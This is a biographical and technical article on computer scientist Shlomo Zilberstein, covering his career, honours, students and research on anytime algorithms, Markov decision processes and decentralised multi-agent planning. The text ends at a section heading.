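# Shlomo Zilberstein: career and research, from anytime algorithms to autonomous systems

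## Career, service to the field and students

Shlomo Zilberstein (born 1960) is an Israeli-American computer scientist who studies how machines should make decisions when they are short of time, information or computing power. He has been a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) since 1993 and directs its Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. His field is automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a course of action and then carry it out. Examples include a robot choosing its route and a self-driving car deciding when to pull out at a junction.

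Zilberstein is known mainly for two bodies of work. In the 1990s he worked out how to build systems from anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. From 2000 he and his students developed the mathematics of planning for teams in which each member sees only part of the situation. Since the mid-2010s a growing share of his papers has dealt with robots and cars that must act safely with incomplete information about the world.

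The same question underlies all of Zilberstein's work, and it appears in his UMass Amherst faculty profile, *Shlomo Zilberstein*: what can it mean for an agent (a program or robot that perceives and acts) to be "rational" when it lacks the knowledge or computing power to find the best action?

### From Israel to Berkeley and Amherst

Zilberstein studied computer science at the Technion, a technical university in Israel, and graduated summa cum laude with a B.A. in 1982. Between 1981 and 1987 he directed research and development in Israel, at the Israel Defense Forces and at Shalev Computers.

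Zilberstein received the Israel Defense Prize in 1992. UMass Amherst lists the prize without giving a reason, as does Zilberstein on his own page there. It came five years after the Israeli projects ended, when he was close to finishing a doctorate in California. It probably recognized something he did in the 1980s, but this is a guess based only on the dates.

Zilberstein received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1993. His Mathematics Genealogy Project entry lists his dissertation as *Operational Rationality Through Compilation of Anytime Algorithms* and his adviser as Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who later became prominent in AI safety. The two have continued to work together, and Zilberstein's page on dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists a robotics conference paper they co-authored as recently as 2024.

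UMass hired him as an assistant professor in the year he graduated, and he has stayed there apart from visiting posts at the Technion (as Lady Davis Visiting Professor in 2000) and the University of Caen in France. In early 2019, UMass Amherst described him as associate dean of research and engagement in the computing college, a post he had left by March 2025. He published steadily throughout, and dblp lists 45 journal articles and 198 conference and workshop papers up to 2025.

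Zilberstein worked on Mars rovers for NASA and on self-driving cars with Nissan. Schmidt Sciences' *Shlomo Zilberstein* lists him in the funder's Science of Trustworthy AI programme.

### Policies, MDPs and bounded rationality

Another of his projects involved robots that deliver packages in an office, according to UMass Amherst's *Shlomo Zilberstein Featured as October Spotlight Scholar*. Such a robot is enough to introduce the ideas the rest of his work depends on.

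Suppose the robot has to reach a room. The short corridor takes two minutes when it is clear, but three times in ten a trolley blocks it and the robot has to turn back, so the whole trip takes ten minutes. The long corridor always takes five. The short corridor takes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 minutes on average, so the robot should try it first.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends this sort of calculation over many steps. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, which packages it still carries), a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative where an action costs something. The robot always knows which state it is in, but it cannot be sure what its next action will bring about. A fixed list of moves is therefore no use to it. It needs a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each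 state it may meet. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward, and under that policy the value V of each state satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

In words: take the action for which the reward now, plus the average value of wherever the robot ends up, is largest. (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.)

If the robot's sensors are too poor to tell the third-floor corridor from the fourth, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Observations are only clues to the state, so the robot keeps a probability for every state it might be in. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief, and the policy now has to assign actions to beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two states, which makes planning far harder. In a 2005 grant abstract, which Neurotree reproduces, Zilberstein wrote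 that good algorithms existed for large MDPs, but that the amount of computation required kept POMDP methods out of most practical applications.

Good sensors don't remove the difficulty, either. A robot that serves 20 rooms and has 30 packages, each delivered or not, faces 20 × 2³⁰ states, or more than 21 billion. It can't delay its deliveries until it finds the perfect policy. Bounded rationality means deciding well when knowledge, time or computing power is too scarce to find the best choice. Zilberstein treats these limits as part of the problem. Thinking uses resources, just as driving down a corridor does, and the agent should take that into account when it decides how much to think.

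### The lab and its grants

The Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab takes its name from this idea. UMass Amherst's *Resource-Bounded Reasoning Research Group* says the lab builds intelligent systems that can work in real time, under uncertainty and with limited computing power. Its main public funder has been the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and the grants show fairly well how the lab's interests changed.

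The first, a Research Initiation Award, ran from 1994 to 1998 and continued his thesis work. Its abstract starts from the claim that, in almost all cases, the deliberation needed to select the optimal action leaves the system worse off overall. A medical diagnosis that arrives too late is an obvious example. The project aimed to develop methods for building large systems from anytime algorithms and for monitoring them as they ran. In 1996 he received a CAREER award, which NSF gives to junior faculty.

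Zilberstein's research changed direction in 2002, when he and his UMass colleague Victor Lesser won a five-year grant under NSF's Information Technology Research programme to study teams of agents. In their proposal, they criticized existing techniques for avoiding a central issue, that agents know different things and cannot share everything all the time. Sharing information uses resources, which a plan should take into account.

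The other grants listed on Neurotree are more varied than the lab's name suggests. From 2000 to 2003, Zilberstein and James Allan worked on search engines that would choose their retrieval techniques for each task, user and computing budget. From 2004 to 2008, he had a grant to automate the moderation of online forums by training classifiers on human moderators' decisions and then trying them on forums without moderators.

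In 2009, Zilberstein and Neil Immerman, a theorist at UMass, began one of two later projects that returned to the foundations of planning. They set out to generate plans with loops, such as "while any boxes remain, unload one", which work for any number of boxes, whereas an ordinary planner given five boxes produces a plan for only five. The hard part is showing that such a loop ends and does its job. Automated theorem proving tends to take impossibly long, so they aimed to do this without it.

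The other project, from 2015, dealt with a shortcut that some planners use. They assume that every action has one certain outcome and plan again when a different one occurs. In the office example, such a planner assumes the short corridor is clear until it meets the trolley. This approach did surprisingly well at the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, but it can lead an agent into a state where it has no valid action. Zilberstein proposed a range of models between ignoring uncertainty and representing all of it. A model's place in that range depends on how many outcomes of each action the planner takes fully into account, and how many times the remaining outcomes may occur before it stops preparing for them.

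People became a major concern of Zilberstein's grants from 2014, first as drivers who may have to take over from a semi-autonomous car. A project that ran from 2022 to 2025 dealt with people near a robot, who may be startled even when it moves efficiently. The project extended the MDP to reward an agent for behaviour that lets an observer infer its intentions. According to the abstract, this may conflict with finishing the task quickly, and managing that conflict is one of the research problems.

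### Journals, conferences and societies

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Researchers volunteer to run most of these conferences and many of the journals, and Zilberstein has done an unusual amount of this volunteer work.

Zilberstein has served as editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), a free journal that began in 1993 as one of the first scientific journals distributed online. He was associate editor-in-chief under Adnan Darwiche in 2010 (JAIR's *Volume 39 MastHead*) and editor-in-chief by 2011, with 29 associate editors (*Volume 40 MastHead*). He still held the post in mid-2012 (*Volume 44 MastHead*), but by early 2014 his former deputy, Craig Boutilier, had succeeded him (*Volume 49 MastHead*). He has also been an associate editor of three other journals, including *Artificial Intelligence*.

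The AI Access Foundation publishes JAIR, and Zilberstein is its chairman.

The main conference in his specialty is the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). He chaired its programme in 2004 and 2015, overseeing the choice of papers, and from 2010 to 2012 he was president of the organisation that runs it. One of his NSF grants paid for American students to travel to the planning summer school attached to the 2009 conference in Thessaloniki.

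The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a non-profit scientific society that covers the whole field and holds a large annual conference. Its members elected Zilberstein a councilor for 2011–14, and he chaired the committee in charge of the conference from 2015 to 2017.

Zilberstein chaired the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the other big general meeting in the field. As of July 2026, UMass Amherst listed him as an IJCAI trustee and as chairman of the AI Access Foundation. He no longer holds the ICAPS presidency, the AAAI council seat or the JAIR editorship.

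### Honours

AAAI elected him a Fellow in 2011, one of six researchers that year. The society gives the title only to people who have made significant contributions, usually over a decade or more. Its reasons for electing him included his work on resource-bounded reasoning, automated planning and decentralised decision making, which covers both the research that began with his thesis and his research on teams.

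He is also a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing. ACM (2022) announced his class of fellows, the class of 2021, on 19 January 2022. The fellowship recognizes the top 1% of ACM's members for technical accomplishment, service or both.

Zilberstein received three honours in 2019. AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award at its conference in Honolulu that winter. The award goes to one person a year, according to UBC's *AAAI 2010 Distinguished Service Award* (2010). In the citation, AAAI praised his "sustained and conscientious service and leadership" and named his AAAI and ICAPS posts, but did not mention his research.

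On April 18, 2019, Zilberstein gave a Distinguished Faculty Lecture at UMass Amherst titled "AI Will Change Everything, But Not So Fast" (blog post, *UMass Amherst Distinguished Faculty Lecture 2019, Professor Shlomo Zilberstein*, 2019). Lecturers receive the Chancellor's Medal, which is the highest recognition the campus gives its faculty, according to UMass Amherst's *Distinguished Faculty Lecture Series*.

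The third came in May, when the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) gave its Influential Paper Award to Zilberstein, Immerman and their former student Daniel Bernstein for their 2000 paper on decentralised control and its 2002 extension.

Zilberstein received the 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, from ACM's special interest group on AI, for the same work. In ACM SIGAI's *Shlomo Zilberstein (2025 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2025), the selection committee credited him with establishing the field of decentralised MDPs and said that later research on how several agents can learn together builds on that field.

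Zilberstein also received ten paper awards between 1998 and 2022. UMass Amherst lists only the conferences and years, but three of the papers can be identified because dblp shows only one paper by Zilberstein in the main proceedings for each. The AAAI 2021 paper was on planning that complies with an ethical theory, and the IJCAI 2020 paper was on the unwanted side effects of an agent's actions. The 2020 IEEE BigData award must be for a paper on a system that recommends career paths to workers.

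### Doctoral students

No single register of his students is complete. Mathematics Genealogy Project lists three and leaves out at least two whose supervision other records confirm.

Bernstein is one of the two, and the earliest student those records confirm. UMass Amherst's *Zilberstein Receives 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award for Multi-Agent Planning Research* calls him Zilberstein's doctoral advisee at the time of the 2000 paper. The paper grew out of a project that Zilberstein and Immerman supervised together during Bernstein's doctorate, according to UMass Amherst's *Information and Computer Science Alumni, Professors Selected for Influential Paper Award*. When the paper received that award in 2019, Zilberstein said that Bernstein's dissertation had laid the foundation for the subject. Raphen Becker followed with a doctorate in 2006.

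Three students finished in 2010. Christopher Amato is now an associate professor at Northeastern University in Boston. He works on robots and on learning in groups of agents, so he has stayed close to Zilberstein's second big subject. Marek Petrik went first to IBM's research centre in Yorktown, New York, and then to the University of New Hampshire. In *Marek Petrik*, he names Zilberstein as his adviser and lists his interests as risk aversion and reinforcement learning (learning a policy by trial and error) from limited data.

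The third was Siddharth Srivastava, who worked with Zilberstein and Immerman on plans with loops. He returned to the topic in a 2015 paper whose coauthors, including Zilberstein and Russell, spanned three academic generations.

The record is thinner for the years after 2010. Rick Freedman lists Zilberstein and the roboticist Roderic Grupen as his research advisers in *People*, a page from his time at UMass, but doesn't say for which degree. Several other people have written with Zilberstein so often that they look like members of the lab. Eric Hansen is the earliest, with joint papers on anytime algorithms and on search from 2001. Akshat Kumar was a frequent co-author in the 2010s. After him come Kyle Hollins Wray, Justin Svegliato, Sandhya Saisubramanian, Connor Basich, Samer Nashed and Saaduddin Mahmud, whose names are on most of the recent papers about cars, side effects and ethics. Some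 or all of these people may well have been his doctoral students, but dblp doesn't record who supervised them.

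## Anytime algorithms: deciding how long to think

Zilberstein's doctoral research dealt with programs that can give a rough answer soon or a better one later. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had described the underlying problem in 1958, writing that the task is to find the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) quote this in a conference tutorial, *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, along with Simon's harsher view that a theory of rationality that ignores complexity is "worse than incomplete", because its solutions may have no practical meaning.

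In the late 1980s, researchers turned Simon's idea into something programmers could use. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy worked on what they called anytime algorithms, and Eric Horvitz on "flexible computation". Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call the two models essentially identical. For example, an anytime algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, can start with any tour and keep rearranging parts of it to make it shorter. The user can stop the program at any point and still have a tour to follow.

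Dean and Boddy also introduced the performance profile, a record of the answer quality to expect from an algorithm after each amount of running time. Horvitz added probabilities, since the same algorithm does better on some problems than on others. He also defined the expected value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from further computing, minus the value lost by spending more time on it. A program should stop as soon as this value is no longer positive. Estimating this value is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

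A robot runs several algorithms, some of which use the output of others. Its route planner, for example, uses a map produced by its vision software, and the two must share the same few seconds. In his 1993 thesis, Zilberstein worked out how to build such a system from anytime algorithms and make the best use of the available time.

### Compilation

Suppose module A makes the map, module B plans the route, and the quality of the final route is the product of their two qualities. After 1, 2 and 3 seconds, A reaches a quality of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, while B reaches 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. If the robot has 4 seconds in total, the best choice is to give each module 2 seconds, for a route quality of 0.56. Giving A 1 second and B 3 yields 0.375, and giving A 3 and B 1 yields 0.54. The same calculation for other total times gives this table.

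| Total time | Time for A | Time for B | Quality of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 4 seconds | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 6 seconds | 3 | 3 | 0.675 |

Zilberstein called building such a table "compilation." It happens before the robot sets out, so the robot only has to look up the right row. The last column is a performance profile for A and B together, so a designer can treat the pair as a single module and combine it with a third.

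Real modules seldom follow a rule as simple as multiplication. A route planner may work well with a slightly blurred map but fail completely with a bad one. Zilberstein therefore used conditional performance profiles, which give the output quality for each combination of running time and input quality. *Anytime Sensing Planning and Action* (Zilberstein and Russell, 1993) describes a robot navigation system that keeps these profiles in a library. The paper also extends the idea of gradual improvement beyond computation to sensing and carrying out the plan.

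Compilation can be easy or very hard, depending on how the modules connect. There are more than 12 billion ways to divide 60 seconds among ten modules in whole seconds, with at least one second each. In 1996 Zilberstein and Russell showed that for a large class of programs the designer doesn't have to search them all. If each module passes its result to only one other, and a better input never makes an output worse, the designer can merge modules a pair at a time, as in the table. Ten modules take nine merges, with fewer than 1,800 splits to compare in each, and the result is still the best possible.

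Dividing the time is harder when several modules use the same result, for example when a route planner and an arm controller both need the map. Time spent on the map helps both, so the best amount for one branch depends on the other, and merging modules in pairs can miss the best division. Zilberstein and Russell proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

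### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Given 4 seconds, the compiled system runs A for 2 seconds and then B for 2. If a person steps in front of the robot after the first 2 seconds, the robot has a good map but no route, although a plan made for 2 seconds would have produced a route of quality 0.30. This happens even if the user can stop either A or B at any moment when it runs alone.

Zilberstein and Russell distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. A user can stop an interruptible algorithm without warning and still get a usable answer. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped earlier.

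Contract algorithms are common outside compiled systems too. For example, a program may divide a map into a grid before it plans, and a finer grid gives a better route but takes longer. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* describes polynomial-time approximation schemes as a rich source of contract algorithms. These schemes let the user choose in advance how close the result must be to the best answer, and a closer result takes longer. Contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, but interruptible ones are more convenient and suit more situations, according to *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002).

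*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991), published two years before the thesis, gives a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The algorithm runs with a contract of 1 second, then restarts with contracts of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the system always keeps the answer from the last contract that finished. The contracts finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds.

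The worst moment to interrupt is just before a contract ends, because the time has gone and the answer has not yet arrived. Just before the contract of length 2ᵏ ends, 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 seconds have passed, and the last finished contract had length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio between them is

(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which is always less than 4. An interruption just before the 15th second, for instance, leaves the user with the answer from a 4-second contract. A user who had known the deadline could have had the answer from a contract of almost 15 seconds.

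This factor of 4 is the schedule's acceleration ratio. On a computer four times as fast, the interruptible version would always do at least as well as a contract algorithm that was given the deadline in advance. The factor measures lost time. The loss of quality is usually smaller, because most anytime algorithms improve fastest at the beginning.

### Can anyone do better than 4?

If each contract is c times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches c²/(c − 1). Doubling (c = 2) gives the lowest value, 4, compared with 4.5 for both c = 1.5 and c = 3.

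In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein, François Charpillet and Philippe Chassaing (1999) showed that no sequence of contracts on a single processor has a ratio below 4, even if it does not grow at a constant rate. They also considered a user who does not know the deadline but knows how likely each possible deadline is. If the user also knows the performance profile, choosing the next contract becomes an MDP whose solution maximizes expected quality at the deadline.

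More processors do help. Bernstein found the best schedule for any number of them, together with Zilberstein and two other colleagues. The processors take contracts in turn, and with m processors each contract is (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the previous one. With two processors, one of them runs contracts of 1, 3 and 9 seconds while the other runs contracts of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6. The acceleration ratio is

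(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m.

This gives a ratio of 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no schedule achieves a lower ratio for any m. As the number of processors grows, the ratio approaches 1, so whether an algorithm is interruptible matters less.

The results assume that each contract starts from scratch and runs on one processor. Some algorithms can reuse work from one run to speed up the next, so their actual loss is smaller than the formula gives. Others are hard to fit to a contract. A fixed-depth search, for example, has a known maximum running time but may finish much sooner.

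The same mathematics applies to a robot looking for a door in a corridor without knowing how far away the door is or in which direction. The robot goes a little way to the left, comes back, goes further to the right, and so on. Even with the best plan, in the worst case it travels 9 times as far as it would if it knew where the door was. Each trip corresponds to a contract, and a ratio of r for contracts becomes 1 + 2r for the robot, so the 9 follows from the ratio of 4 for contracts.

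### When to stop, and when to check

An algorithm can stop at a deadline, but more often there is no deadline, and each extra second makes the answer a little less useful. Hansen and Zilberstein describe this with a utility function U(q, t), the value of having an answer of quality q at time t. In many cases, this is the value of the answer itself minus a penalty for the time taken.

If the algorithm's progress is predictable, the program can choose the running time with the highest expected utility and let the algorithm run without checking it. Progress on AI problems tends to vary a lot, though, so it makes sense to check the answer from time to time and decide again how long to run. This requires a different kind of profile that gives the probability of each future quality based on the quality reached so far.

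The obvious rule is to continue as long as the expected benefit of one more step outweighs the harm done by the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this short-sighted rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time and if a further step, once it stops being worthwhile, never becomes worthwhile again. Diminishing returns satisfy the second condition as long as each second of delay does at least as much harm as the one before.

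But some algorithms make no progress for a while and then improve suddenly. Suppose an answer is worth 50 points now, will still be worth 50 after one second, and will be worth 70 after two, while each second of waiting subtracts 5 points. The short-sighted rule stops the algorithm immediately because one more second would reduce the net value from 50 to 45, even though two more seconds would raise it to 60.

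Hansen and Zilberstein's solution was to plan the whole series of decisions in advance. Their method treats stopping as an MDP in which the state is the current quality and time, and the only actions are to stop and to continue:

V(q, t) = max [ U(q, t), Σ_q′ P(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) ].

Here Δt is one time step, and P(q′ | q, Δt) is the probability that the quality rises from q to q′ during it. The program works backwards from the last possible moment and stores the better action for every combination of quality and time. With 20 levels of quality and 100 time steps, this takes about 40,000 small calculations, all done before the algorithm starts. While the algorithm runs, the program only has to look up the stored action.

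Checking the answer can itself take a lot of computation, and the most original part of the paper accounts for this. The program now chooses how long to run the algorithm before the next decision, and whether to check the answer then or stop without checking.

Another example shows the value of checking the answer while the program runs. The answer again starts at 50 points, and each second subtracts 5. The answer will rise to 70 and stay there, but it is equally likely to take one second or two. Running for two seconds without checking yields 60 points. If the program checks after one second, half the time it can stop with 65 points, and the other half it continues and ends with 60, for an average of 62.5. The check is therefore worth making if it lowers the score by less than 2.5 points. If it lowers the score by more, the program should run for two seconds without checking.

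Judging how good an answer is takes computing time. The length of a tour is easy to read off, but the tour's quality depends on how close it comes to the shortest one, which may be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. That shortest length isn't available to the program, so it has to estimate quality, for instance by calculating a length that no tour could beat.

The proof of optimality also assumes that nothing besides current quality helps predict future quality. An algorithm that has been stuck at one quality level for a minute therefore gets the same forecast as one that has just reached that level. Hansen and Zilberstein thought this assumption worked well for many anytime algorithms, but acknowledged that quality is not the best predictor for some.

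### What if the profile is wrong?

The methods described so far all depend on performance profiles, which someone has to produce. As early as 1995, Grass and Zilberstein's *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* described a programming environment for building applications from anytime algorithms, and argued that these algorithms would not spread widely without such tools.

Ruml and Do saw the profiles as a reason to avoid the approach. In *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, they objected that existing methods needed extensive training data to decide when to stop. Their alternative for shortest-path problems, BUGSY, builds the user's preferences about time and cost into the search.

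The most thorough criticism came from Zilberstein's own lab. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that building a profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems, which can take days or weeks. The algorithm has to run to the end on each sample, which may be impossible for the hardest problems. Any change to the algorithm or the computer means starting again. The resulting profile is an average, which may not fit the problem at hand, and the samples are based on a guess about which problems the system will be given.

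Their replacement needs no preparation. About every tenth of a second, the program records the quality of the current answer and fits a curve to all the values so far, using a type that rises quickly and then flattens, such as a logarithm. It extends the curve into the future, subtracts a penalty for the time used, and stops when no later point looks better than the present one. It refits the curve after each measurement, so the forecast improves during the run.

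Svegliato and colleagues compared this method with Hansen and Zilberstein's, mostly on sets of 50 problems. On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, the new method lost an average of 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable utility, while the older one, with its stored policy, lost 1.8% to 3.7%. They also tested short-sighted versions of both, which lost far more, 14% to 37% with the new method and 34% to 57% with the old. On the scheduling and assignment problems they report in detail, the full version of the new method scored 1% to 7% higher than the old.

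The largest differences came from a simulated robot whose path planner gradually reduced the risk of hitting an obstacle. The new method scored 88 against 79 in an office, and 88 against 56 and 87 against 71 on two maps of coal mines. The researchers then tried it on a real robot in an office full of boxes. The robot took a dangerous route between the boxes when they set a high cost of time, but planned for longer and went around them when they set a low one.

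The new method could beat a policy that Hansen and Zilberstein had proved optimal because their proof assumes an exact profile, and a profile compiled from other problems, with quality and time rounded into a few levels, is never exact. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the percentages depend on how the researchers weighted time against quality. They also tested algorithms known to have diminishing returns, which suits the curves they fitted. The new method would probably mispredict an algorithm that stalls and then improves suddenly, since nothing in the flat stretch reveals the jump to come. A profile from past runs would at least show that such jumps happen.

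Researchers still use this work to decide whether more planning is worth the resources it takes. Itai Zilberstein and Steve Chien (2026), in *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations*, cite both Shlomo Zilberstein's work from the 1990s and the paper with Hansen. They schedule observations for hundreds of Earth-observing satellites, whose schedules keep going out of date as new requests arrive, such as a request to watch a wildfire. Most such systems calculate a new schedule after every change, which on a satellite uses up scarce computing power and radio messages. Here, each satellite first estimates whether a new schedule would be enough of an improvement to justify using those resources. In simulations this saved resources while keeping the schedules useful. The paper's scheduling algorithm is meant for NASA's FAME mission,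 in which more than 60 spacecraft are to coordinate their observations.

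## Planning by several agents with partial information

Most states of a large MDP never matter in practice. The office robot has billions of states, but a sensible delivery round passes through only a tiny fraction of them. In 2001 Hansen and Zilberstein published LAO*, a search method that takes advantage of this to find the best policy from a given starting state without examining every state.

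An older method, AO*, did the same for policies without loops. It calculates values backwards from the end of each branch, so it can't handle loops, which have no end. But many good policies have loops. For example, a robot whose gripper sometimes slips should keep trying until it grasps the package.

LAO* starts with an optimistic estimate for every state it has not yet examined. It finds the policy that looks best on current estimates, examines a new state that this policy could reach, and recalculates the values with ordinary MDP methods, which can handle loops. It stops when the best-looking policy leads only to states it has already examined. Because the estimates were optimistic, no policy through the remaining states can be better. The repeated recalculation is slow, and *Iterative Bounding LAO* (2010) calls it the method's main drawback. Hansen and Zilberstein also proposed a variant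 that needs less computation because it updates each state at most once before examining the next new state.

LAO* is meant for one agent that always knows the state. Zilberstein's work on teams drops both assumptions.

### The model

Suppose two robots have to push a box together. They could keep telling each other what they see, but that takes time they could spend pushing. Between messages, each robot has only its own sensors to go on. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman used this example in 2000 to introduce *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, in which they defined the decentralised POMDP, or DEC-POMDP. For m agents it consists of:

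- a finite set S of states, one of which is the starting state
- a set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i
- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ) that state s leads to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to aₘ
- a single reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ), which the whole team shares
- a set Ωᵢ of observations for each agent i, and the probability O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′) that the agents receive observations o₁ to oₘ
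- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A local policy specifies what one agent should do after every sequence of observations it might have received. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward over T steps. One planner can work out all the local policies in advance, and the agents act on their own only when they carry out those policies.

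A DEC-MDP is a DEC-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. For example, two robots might each observe their own exact position and nothing about the other's. Their combined observations reveal the full state, but each robot has to act without knowing where the other is. With a single agent, a DEC-POMDP is a POMDP, and a DEC-MDP is essentially an MDP.

### Why a second agent makes such a difference

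Researchers often test their methods on the multi-agent tiger problem. Two agents face two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step an agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the left or the right, but may hear it on the wrong side.

With 3 actions and 2 observations, a policy for two steps needs a first action and one further action for each observation, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. A policy for t + 1 steps consists of a first action and a t-step policy for each observation. If Qₜ is the number of t-step policies, then

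Qₜ₊₁ = |A| × Qₜ^|Ω|,

which gives 3 × 27² = 2,187 policies for three steps. A planner for two agents has to choose a pair of policies, so the number is squared.

| Steps | Policies for one agent | Pairs for two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 206 trillion |

Squaring the number of policies is only part of the difficulty. A single agent also has 14 million policies for four steps, but it doesn't have to compare complete policies. It can combine everything it has heard into a belief, such as an 85% chance that the tiger is on the left, and look for the best way to continue from there.

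Two agents can't do this separately. The team does best when both open the treasure door together, so an agent that has heard the tiger on the left needs to consider what its partner may have heard and what the partner would do in each case. The partner's best policy depends on the first agent's in the same way. Each agent's belief therefore has to cover the other agent's policy as well as the state, and that policy isn't settled until planning ends.

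### The complexity theorem

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman worked out exactly how hard the problem is, using three classes from complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

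In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. ("Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.) Bernstein and colleagues later proved that the same problem is NEXP-complete for a DEC-POMDP with two or more agents. All these results assume fewer steps than states.

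P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time method can solve DEC-POMDPs. Nobody had been able to rule one out for POMDPs. Exact methods for DEC-POMDPs will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Without a limit on the number of steps, the decentralised problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

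The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board. Some types of tile may not lie next to each other, a particular type must go in the top left corner, and the question is whether the board can be filled. This is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous board. Twenty binary digits can specify a board with about a million squares on each side, or about a trillion in all.

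Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square, without seeing the other's, and names a tile for it. If both agents have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed to touch. The reward is −1 if the two answers break a rule and 0 otherwise. Since an agent's answer can depend only on its own square, its policy amounts to a complete tiling of the board. Any pair of squares may come up, so a single mistake makes the expected reward negative. The agents can therefore average zero only if a correct tiling exists.

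The task itself has to stay small for the comparison to prove anything. Recording both positions in the state would require an astronomical number of states. Instead, the process reveals the positions one binary digit at a time and tracks only whether they are equal, adjacent or in the corner. For the trillion-square board, this takes 80 steps.

The 2000 paper also covered DEC-MDPs with three or more agents by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but can't act. This turns a two-agent DEC-POMDP into a DEC-MDP without making the problem any easier.

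This left open the case of the two-agent DEC-MDP, which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues settled in 2002 in a longer paper with the same title. Here at least one agent must see whatever the state records about how the squares are related, and it could use this to adjust its tile. In their proof, the agents therefore choose their tiles first and then repeat their positions digit by digit, so the process computes the relationship only once the tiles are fixed. To stop an agent from repeating a false position, the process stores one digit of the position, unknown to the agent, and penalises a mismatch. DEC-MDPs are therefore NEXP-complete for two or more agents, just like DEC-POMDPs.

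### Exact planning

*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) presented the first exact planning algorithm for the general problem that did better than trying every policy. The algorithm starts with one-step policies for the end of the task and builds longer ones from them. After each round it discards any policy that an agent could replace without loss, whatever the state and whatever the other agents do. The other agents then have fewer possibilities to prepare for, so they can often discard more of their own policies. Game theorists call this iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

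Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, now including Amato, reported a small test on two nodes that share a radio channel. Each node can hold one message at a time. The two nodes together earn a point for each message that gets through, but their messages collide if both send at once. Trying every policy filled the computer's 2 gigabytes of memory after three steps. The new algorithm completed four steps while keeping only about 1% of the policies.

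In 2005, Daniel Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced MAA*, an exact method that searches forwards from the first step. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* found that MAA* and the other exact methods of the time could solve only very small problems. The paper proposed a method based on integer programming that was much faster in practice.

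### Planning with limited memory

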